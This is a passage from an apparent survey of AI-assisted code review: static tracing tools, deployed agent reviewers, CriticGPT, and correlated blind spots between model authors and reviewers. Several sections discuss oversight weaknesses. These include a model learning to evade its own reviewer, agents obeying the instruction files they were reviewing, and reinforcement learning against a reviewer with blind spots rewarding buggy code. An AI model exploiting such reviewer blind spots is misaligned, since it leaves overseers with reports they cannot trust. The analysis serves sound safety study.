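|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |

A short list of names improved RepoAudit and CodeQL more than any change of model in the study. RepoAudit still had problems because the model often described paths incompletely or in a form the rest of the software couldn't read. An agent can recover from such mistakes because it isn't tied to a fixed sequence of prompts.

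Tracing by program still has advantages. The agents tended to miss vulnerabilities in larger files, while file size hardly affected IRIS, because CodeQL works on a graph of the program instead of its text. An agent can also misread a path that a tracer would follow correctly. In the image editor ImageMagick, Claude Code dismissed a memory leak because a later line freed the memory, but the function returned before reaching that line.

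On 24 projects in active development, about 95% of the RepoAudit warnings checked were false with GPT-5.4, as were 98% of those from IRIS with GPT-4. For Codex, 9% were false in C and C++ and 32% in Java, but it reported only about two problems per project. Codex also judged which warnings were real, so it could have favoured its own. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94%. The cost could also be much higher than in the original RepoAudit tests, reaching $1,248 for one project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

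### Which neighbours in the call graph matter

A simpler use of the call graph is to choose extra code for the prompt. *VulEval* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) collected 4,196 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ and extracted 347,533 callers and called functions around the affected code. Only 9,538 of these, fewer than 3%, counted as relevant to a vulnerability, so the call graph supplies far more candidates than a reviewer needs.

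For the most recent vulnerabilities, ChatGPT's F1 score was 14.2% when it saw only the function being checked. Adding the relevant neighbours raised the score to 15.8%, but adding those chosen by text similarity lowered it to 13.3%. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so current models might benefit more from the right code. The choice of neighbours would still matter, as it did when search tools chose the code for AACR-Bench.

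Wen and colleagues counted a neighbour as relevant only if the fix had changed it. Their labels therefore leave out unchanged code that a reviewer needs to read, as do the reference fixes used to judge coding agents.

### Letting the model decide what to trace

Newer systems let the model request a trace when it needs one. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes tools a model can call, including one that returns a program slice, meaning only the lines that affect a chosen point. *APG* (2026) offers agents 38 such analyses. On-demand tracing suits a reviewer who already suspects a problem, because a slice can bring together lines from distant functions without the code in between.

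Models can also write the analyser's queries. *QLCoder* (2025) generates complete CodeQL queries from descriptions of known vulnerabilities. It succeeded in 31 of 48 cases of access to forbidden files, but in only one of six involving permissions, authorization or access control. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but these flaws are the most like the one in the account service. *ARQ* (2026) improves existing queries for C and C++, using small programs that it runs to check whether they contain the bug.

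According to *Less Is More* (2026), QLCoder performed worse when its agent could compile and run queries without limits, because the model overused this ability.

OpenAI decided not to start its security agent from a static analyser's report. *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that a list of findings would draw the agent towards places the analyser had already searched and lead it to adopt the analyser's assumptions. OpenAI is defending its own product here. Tools that an agent calls on demand would avoid much of this problem.

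OpenAI's other objection also applies to those tools. Suppose a website checks that a link leads to an approved address, then decodes the link and redirects the user to it. An analyser can trace the link through the check to the redirect, but to find the bug, a reviewer still has to notice that the check is inadequate because decoding can turn an approved link into a different one.

### What a tracer would find in the account service

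Tracing could help with the stale permissions, but only if someone first supplied the analyser with two facts. The first is that `Account.get` returns what `account.save` stored. `deactivate_account` saves the new value of `active` to the database, and `permissions_for` loads it from there. Li, Dutta and Naik found that static analysis struggles with data that passes through something outside the program, such as a file. Without that first fact, a database poses the same problem.

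With that fact, the trace leads from `account.active = False` to the reassuring line in `permissions_for`. The new value is harmless there, but the cached permissions cause the bug.

The second fact is therefore the rule that code that changes a field must clear any cached result that depends on it. RepoAudit already searches for memory leaks using a rule of the same form, that code that allocates memory must free it. A tracer with the cache rule could report that `deactivate_account` changes `active` and never clears the cache. The rule would be worth writing because it applies to almost any program with a cache.

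The billing loop is harder, because it never reads `active` and there is no flow of that value to follow. Someone could still describe the bug in the terms that IRIS uses:

| Role | In the billing loop |
|---|---|
| Source | Accounts that `Account.where` returns |
| Sink | `charge` |
| Sanitizer | A check that the account is active |

An analyser with this description could find the path from `Account.where` to `charge` and report that nothing on it checks `active`. But whoever wrote the description would already know that inactive customers shouldn't be charged, which is what the reviewer missed. A model could suggest such rules, as it suggests sinks in IRIS. However, IRIS uses a model to look for well-known types of vulnerability, while this rule would have to be derived from the account service by asking what must never happen to an inactive account.

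Unwritten conventions also cause false alarms. In the multimedia project gpac, CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about possible null values. Li, Jiang and colleagues traced 4,827 of them to functions that, by the project's conventions, never return null when used as intended. The callers left out the null check on purpose, but CodeQL couldn't detect the convention.

Some conventions are visible in the code. Paina and colleagues mention a method by Lin and colleagues that looks for code lacking the protective checks found in similar places. If nine other loops skipped inactive accounts, such a tool could flag the billing loop as the exception, but the example has no such loops. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) argues that patterns can't fully capture many flaws and tries to infer what the developers took for granted. For `deactivate_account`, that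 might be the assumption that every other part of the service ignores inactive accounts.

Whether a trace finds a missing table entry depends on where it starts. The notification table `SENDERS` has no entry for push messages, so a trace that starts from its entries would find nothing wrong. A trace that starts from "push" in the list of contact options could reach the failed lookup, if the analyser could follow the customer's choice through the database.

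Even a complete trace can miss a bug that depends on a setting. Suppose a configuration file sets the lifetime of the permission cache to zero seconds on the developers' computers and an hour on the live service. The functions and the connections between them are the same in both places, but only the live service has the bug. Without the setting's value, an analyser can either warn about every cache that might be switched on or give no warning.

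## Models reviewing model-written code in practice

The agents and tracing tools described so far examined old code in experiments. Many companies now use similar agents every day to review new changes, and models often wrote those changes too.

### How common it is

In a survey that the engineering publication LeadDev released in November 2026, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The respondents were 377 engineers and engineering leaders from the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer and benefits if companies worry about review, sponsored the survey.

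In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what else a change could affect, which they need to do to catch a non-local bug. The survey also found that 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. That guards against false alarms, but it doesn't catch bugs the AI reviewer missed.

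Since September 2026, an AI reviewer's approval can also count towards the number that many repositories require before a change can be merged. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let GitHub's assistant Copilot give one of these approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the change is ready, but this assessment doesn't count as an approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Together, the two updates seem to let Copilot approve code that Copilot wrote, if an administrator permits it.

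Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. A company might let it approve changes to `accounts/` but not to `billing/`. That rule wouldn't stop Copilot from approving the `deactivate_account` pull request, which changes only a file in `accounts/` even though the bug shows up in billing.

To help with scattered logic, GitHub updated Copilot in November so that it can read related public repositories during a review and find code that depends on the change (*Copilot code review*, 2026). The same update lets Copilot choose between three levels of effort based on how complex and risky a pull request looks. A four-line function that looks routine could easily get the lightest review, even if a lot of other code depends on it. GitHub gives no detection rates for either feature.

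InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim as minimizing human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%, according to the blogger paddo's summary in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026).

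### Human review under three times the volume

The most detailed measurements of what happens to human review come from a software company that isn't an AI laboratory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

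| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that got none roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month while approving about twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure attention directly.

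The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Agents now do a larger share of the review work and have more to examine in each change. In CRBugBench, longer diffs made bugs harder for agents to find.

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. They would probably miss the billing bug, because the first wrong bill might go out a month later, and a developer would fix it by adding a check to the billing loop, without reverting `deactivate_account`. The revert figures from the Claude Code team have the same limitation.

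This is one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools and a public target, so other companies may have changed less. Results from open-source projects point in a similar direction, though. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI-generated pull requests it studied on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily free up people's time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, people opened about 8% more pull requests, bots opened about 5% more, and the maintainers' overall workload rose.

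### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Before agents could search repositories, OpenAI began training models to check other models' code. In 2024, it introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiqued ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes it as a way to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because they were missing bugs and their ratings shape later models.

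They trained it in four steps:

1. A contractor edited a piece of ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor ranked several critiques of the edited code. Knowing where the bug was made it easier to tell a good critique from one that merely sounded good.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
4. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

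To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

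CriticGPT also invented problems far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but included more false ones. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how strongly to favour longer critiques. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

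One of the bugs CriticGPT found was in a function ChatGPT wrote to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. The bug is easy to miss, but everything a reviewer needs to find it is in the function.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only short pieces of code, without several files or a repository to search. They added that real bugs can be spread over many lines of a program, which they hadn't investigated. Their training method would have made such cases hard to study. Contractors planted bugs in short answers, where a reader could recognise them from the answer alone, so CriticGPT got no practice in looking elsewhere. Each of its comments also had to refer to a quoted passage, which is a problem when the bug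 is a missing check and there is no code to quote.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

By late 2025, an OpenAI agent was reviewing every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 external ones a day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They call the earlier CriticGPT, which Trębacz also worked on, unsuitable for practical use.

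The largest difference is that the new reviewer can search the repository and run code, while the usual one sees little more than the diff. In the researchers' comparison, GPT-5 with only the diff made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also search the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

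In SWE-PRBench, extra code made reviews worse, but software chose that code in advance, whereas OpenAI's agent could choose what to read and test whether suspected bugs were real. OpenAI's comparison added both abilities at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Trębacz and colleagues also don't report separate results for non-local bugs.

The reviewer seems to be somewhat less effective on code that Codex wrote. It comments on 36% of pull requests generated entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. This gap might only mean that people respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

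A second test measured recall directly. The researchers took problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much reasoning the new reviewer could do. At every level, it found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. Recall fell faster for Codex's code as they reduced the reasoning. One possible reason is that Codex had already fixed its more obvious mistakes, leaving harder ones for the reviewer. The test can't detect problems that both review models miss, because it includes only those the earlier model found.

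The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the writer and reviewer might share some errors. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. So far, they consider the reviewer about as effective on model-written code as on human-written code, although they call their evidence indirect.

### Why precision costs more when logic is scattered

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report the findings with the highest expected benefit:

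P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P is a probability and C is a loss. Suppose catching a bug before the merge saves 60 minutes, and the trust lost to a false alarm counts as 20 minutes, on top of the time spent checking it. All the figures here are invented.

| Possible finding in the account service | Chance that it is correct | Minutes to check | Expected benefit in minutes |
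|---|---|---|---|
| The function sets `active` to `True` by mistake | 90% | 2 | 50 |
| Billing might still charge inactive accounts | 30% | 15 | −11 |
| The same suspicion, after a test run charged an inactive account | 90% | 5 | 47 |

The billing bug is equally serious in the second and third rows, and the agent should keep quiet about it in the second only because it hasn't gathered the evidence. The diff is enough evidence for the typo, but for a non-local bug the agent has to find the other file, read it and perhaps run something before it should comment. If it runs out of time or doesn't think the search is worthwhile, the developer never hears of the suspicion. A reviewer with a strict standard of proof will therefore probably fail to report more non-local bugs than bugs visible in the diff, unless it also gets more time to investigate.

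OpenAI hasn't published results that would test this prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol found more bugs in CRBugBench when given the comprehensive prompt, which is consistent with the prediction, but the benchmark doesn't show how many of the extra bugs were non-local.

Reading more of the repository can't always show whether the code has a bug. The company might intend to bill deactivated customers until their contracts end, for example, and not have recorded this in any file. Asking the code's author "Should deactivated accounts still be billed?" would then be more useful than staying silent. The author can answer in a few seconds, so the question is worth asking even if a bug is unlikely.

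Teams can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to favor precision or recall. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. When a reviewer reports only what it can prove, a clean review may mean that it found no possible problems, or that it found some it couldn't prove and left them out.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic introduced a review service, Code Review, in March 2026 for teams whose developers had begun to skim pull requests. Its documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves and removes false alarms. The service then ranks the findings by severity and posts them as comments, but doesn't approve or block the change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and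 costs $15–25.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports results from the company's own use of its Code Review service. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service found problems in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, but only 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

That last figure isn't the same as 99% precision, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. Anthropic also doesn't report recall, so the results can't show which bugs the service misses. Small changes contain less code that could be wrong, which would explain at least part of the difference between 84% and 31%. But the service also reviews trivial changes more lightly, and a trivial change can cause a non-local bug.

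Two of Anthropic's examples suggest that the service can find such bugs. In one, a one-line change would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. In the other, the agents were reviewing a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system, when they found an older bug in neighbouring code that erased the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. Anthropic chose to publish these successes, so they don't show how often the service finds such bugs.

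The service labels a finding "Important" if someone should fix it before the merge and "Pre-existing" if the pull request didn't introduce it, as was the case for the bug in TrueNAS. The billing bug doesn't fit neatly into either category. The loop has always lacked a check, but that did no harm until the new function made accounts inactive. An agent that found the missing check could label it "Pre-existing", and the author might then merge the change before fixing the loop.

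Teams can add rules in a `REVIEW.md` file, which every agent in the review service receives as its highest-priority instructions. An example rule in the documentation is to always check that database queries stay within the customer's own data. The account service could have a similar rule that any code serving or charging an account must check whether the account is active. Such rules resemble the plan documentation that Letovsky and Soloway proposed, but a good rule is more likely to have an effect here because agents read it before every review.

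### Who checks the rules

A wrong or outdated rule is also more likely to have an effect. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed the files that tell agents how to work in a repository, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, and found that about 72% got no substantive review of those changes.

To test whether AI reviewers could fill the gap, they collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files and checked by hand that each was justified. They then gave three review agents the full repository as it stood when the human reviewers saw it. An agent got credit for a concern only if two human judges could point to a passage in its review that raised the same concern.

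| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule, command or example is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A fact about the project is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| A command or link doesn't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The content is out of date | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A file, command or practice never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All concerns, including types not listed here | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

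Together, the three agents covered only 6.9% of the concerns. The authors later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed.

Part of the explanation may be that these products look for bugs in code, while many of the human concerns were about whether a rule was useful or complete. Yang, He and Zhou point out that similar tools do far better on code, for example in c-CRAB. Almost a third of the Codex reviews were very short and didn't engage with the instructions at all. At least one of the supposed errors is also debatable. Two agents called Java 25 the latest version with long-term support, which the researchers count as a fabrication because the human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. But Java 25 did get that status in September 2025, so the agents may have judged an older change by later facts.

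The result in the last row before the total is harder to excuse, because all three agents had the repository and only had to look for a file mentioned in the instructions to find that it didn't exist. In one case from Microsoft's Azure tools for Go, the instructions referred to an old `services/` directory that wasn't there. A human reviewer noticed the error, but OpenCode praised the same passage for describing the folder structure correctly.

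Access to the repository doesn't help if an agent sees no reason to check a claim. The set-up may have discouraged checking, because the agents loaded the instruction file as part of their own instructions and in several cases obeyed the rules they were supposed to review. In the account service, an agent might add the line "billing skips inactive accounts" to `AGENTS.md`. If nobody checked the line, the next agent to review `deactivate_account` would have a reason not to open `billing/monthly.py`.

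## When author and reviewer miss the same bugs

A reviewer helps only if it finds bugs the author missed, and high recall doesn't guarantee that. If a model reviews code it wrote, the remaining bugs are ones it has already missed once. A different model helps only if it tends to miss different bugs.

### Authors lose track of distant code too

In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to make 100 large changes to 29 software systems, such as the programming language Python and the data platform Kafka. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code. For each change, the agent received a design proposal of about 5,000 words and had to work out which code to modify. Human developers had modified about 65 files per change. The researchers tested 28 combinations of a model and an agent program. The best two, both using Claude Opus 5, each completed 14 of the 100 changes.

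The researchers compared each failed attempt with the developers' solution to find out why it failed. They used fixed rules to detect visible problems, such as changing only some of the necessary modules, and a language model that wasn't given the outcome to identify misunderstood requirements and poor planning. If an attempt had several problems, they divided the failure among them in proportion to their confidence in each. For example, a failure with a confidence of 0.6 for a missed module and 0.3 for a faulty edit would count as two-thirds missed module and one-third faulty edit.

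The researchers could analyse an average of about 93 failures per agent in this way. Of these, 30.9 came from failing to locate the right code and 25.3 from faulty editing. In 30.0 of the 30.9 location failures, the agent had reached some of the right modules but missed others. Locating code was the largest problem for 19 of the 28 agents, and editing for the other nine.

These figures are based on a single human solution, and a different valid design could touch other files. In changes this large, a missed module may also result from an earlier mistake. But when the researchers gave three agents a list of files and interfaces from the developers' solution, all three did much better. Opus 5 in Claude Code went from 14 completed tasks to 34, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex went from 3 to 25. Some of the gain may come from the interface descriptions rather than the list of files.

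The agents sometimes opened a file that the developers had changed but didn't modify it themselves. They opened 46–86% of these existing files, depending on the agent, but modified only 37–65% (leaving out one agent that often ran out of time).

If the author model omits the billing loop, its diff won't mention billing at all. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also two of the reviewers in CRBugBench, so the same model could overlook billing both when writing a change and when reviewing it. Peng and colleagues didn't have any model review the failed changes, so we don't know how often this would happen.

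### Programs that fail together

Engineers asked a similar question about human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than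 99.9% of the time.

If pᵢ is the share of tests that program i fails, and the programs fail independently, the chances that none or exactly one of them fails a given test are:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, there would be about 127 shared failures over a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

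Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to test whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it incorrectly. The researchers had tested only one small program, and they had originally said that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

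Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. Using a different agent often didn't help. In 158 pairs of programs by different agents, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

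Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. A majority vote easily corrects for one bad program when the other two are good, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

Neither experiment tested code review. The programmers and agents all wrote their code from scratch, while a reviewer starts from the author's code. That code gives the reviewer something concrete to question, but it can also lead the reviewer to make the same wrong assumption as the author.

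### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

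Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.42. The published measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

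The researchers then had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

These models are now old, and the questions weren't about code. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. One wrong option can be more tempting than the rest, and if the answer key contains an error, the best models will agree on an answer that counts as wrong. The results are a good reason to measure overlap between reviewers, but we can't infer from them how large it is for scattered logic.

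### Does a different reviewer help?

Experiments on code have had mixed results. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them and returned a final version of each program.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
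|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own wrong programs on a second look, so most of those mistakes weren't true blind spots. Claude fixed a few more of them, but it was also the stronger programmer. On Claude's own ten failures, GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude. Ten failures is a small sample, and a reviewer that returns a whole program may have solved the problem again. These were single-file problems with a full description, so no reviewer had to look for distant code.

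Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found that writing tests in a new session can help more than switching to a different model. They planted 46 faults in three small web services and compared tests written by different models. Tests by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had built the software, caught 85% of the faults on average. Tests it wrote in a new session, without the earlier conversation, caught 95%. Tests by GPT-5.5 caught 85%.

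For example, the specification said that repeating a payment request must not charge the user twice, even if the user has logged in again since. The builder had programmed this correctly but never tested it. When the researchers planted a fault there and a similar one in another function, the builder's tests missed both in all five runs. The new session caught them in six of ten cases. The new session may have done better than GPT-5.5 partly because it used almost twice as many tokens. All the testers had a precise specification.

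Models can recognise many security flaws in their own code too. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 pieces of code that the models themselves had written and that a program had proved vulnerable. The models identified the problem in 70 of them (79%). The prompt asked specifically about security, though, which hinted at what to look for.

A second review helps less when the reviewer lacks a fact needed to spot the bug. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke industry-specific rules and had each of four models review every bug five times. One function accepted a code for the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which US coding rules forbid. All four models missed this in every run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude called the swapped values correct in all five runs,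 while Gemini caught the mistake every time.

Zietsman chose the bugs to test the argument that AI review is circular without a specification, so the results don't measure how common such failures are. They do show that a different model can help when it has learned the relevant rule, as Gemini had for fuel reserves. But no public model could have learned a company's unpublished policy on billing deactivated customers.

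### Lists that barely overlap

Other evidence suggests that models find quite different bugs. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 100 of their 121 findings came from only one model, 20 from two and one from all three.

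One of the bugs could crash a service that adds files to an archive. The library treated a certain kind of bad input as a warning almost everywhere, but in one place the same input caused an error that stopped the whole program. Only Claude found the bug. According to Echo, GLM never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

Each model searched each project only once, so some of the difference may be chance. Some findings were also wrong, as 13 of the 55 that the models rated as severe didn't work at all when Echo tried to exploit them. Short lists from a large pool will also tend to differ. If a project has 300 bugs that models can find and two models each report a random 50, their lists will share only about eight. The project could still have another 200 bugs that neither model can find.

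PROBE came closer to measuring that second kind of overlap. Other models found very few of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna had missed in every run. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models in CRBugBench, switching from another model to Claude Opus 5 lost at most 1.2% of the bugs, so a second review by one of those models would have added little to Opus 5's.

Both results can be true. A second model is worth running to find more bugs overall, but it may not help much in catching a particular bug that the first model missed.

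The model is only one of the things an author and a reviewer can share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists others, including training data, tools, instructions and the standard against which they check the code. If both rely on a specification that has no billing rules, replacing the reviewer with another company's model won't supply them.

### What is left after one review and after two

CRBugBench's figures allow a rough calculation of how overlap affects the bugs that remain. A set of 1,000 bugs with the same mix as its open-source tasks would contain 461 diff-visible bugs and 539 non-local ones. If a reviewer finds half of the non-local bugs, then with the odds ratio of 2.621 it finds 72.4% of the diff-visible ones (2.621 / 3.621).

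The first review leaves 461 × 0.276 ≈ 127 diff-visible bugs and 539 × 0.5 ≈ 270 non-local bugs. A second reviewer with the same recall could then do very well or achieve nothing:

| Stage | Diff-visible bugs left | Non-local bugs left | Non-local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 461 | 539 | 54% |
| After one review | 127 | 270 | 68% |
| After a second review with independent misses | 35 | 135 | 79% |
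| After a second review with identical misses | 127 | 270 | 68% |

Both versions of the second reviewer find about 60% of the original 1,000 bugs, so they would get the same benchmark score, but one removes another 227 bugs and the other removes none. To predict what a second reviewer will add, we need to know its recall on the bugs that the first one missed. In both PROBE and CRBugBench, the misses in repeated runs were closer to identical than to independent.

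The author could also do the first review by checking its own code before submitting it. Non-local bugs would then make up a larger share of the bugs that reach the reviewer.

The review halves the number of non-local bugs, but their share of the remaining bugs rises because the review removes a larger fraction of the diff-visible ones. With the mix in the company's private code, where only 22.8% of bugs are diff-visible, non-local bugs would make up 86% of those left after one review. The 50% reduction in non-local bugs is an assumption, and the odds ratio may not hold for other reviewers.

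### When the reviewer's verdict is the reward

Companies can also use reviewers to train the models that write code. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to produce ones like those that received high rewards. If the reward is a reviewer's verdict, code with a bug the reviewer can't detect gets the same reward as correct code.

Suppose a model writes two versions of `deactivate_account`. The first is the four-line function, and the second also clears the cached permissions and removes the customer's plan. A reviewer that never opens the permissions or billing file reports no problems with either version, so training does not favor the second.

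Training could even favour a short version with a bug over a longer, correct one. Suppose the reviewer finds the bug in the short version with probability r and raises a false alarm about the extra lines in the long one with probability f. If every complaint reduces the reward equally, the correct version gets a higher average reward only if r is greater than f. With r at 50% and f at 5%, training pushes the model strongly towards correct code, even though the reviewer misses half of such bugs. But if the reviewer has a blind spot and r is only 2%, with f unchanged, training pushes the model towards the bug.

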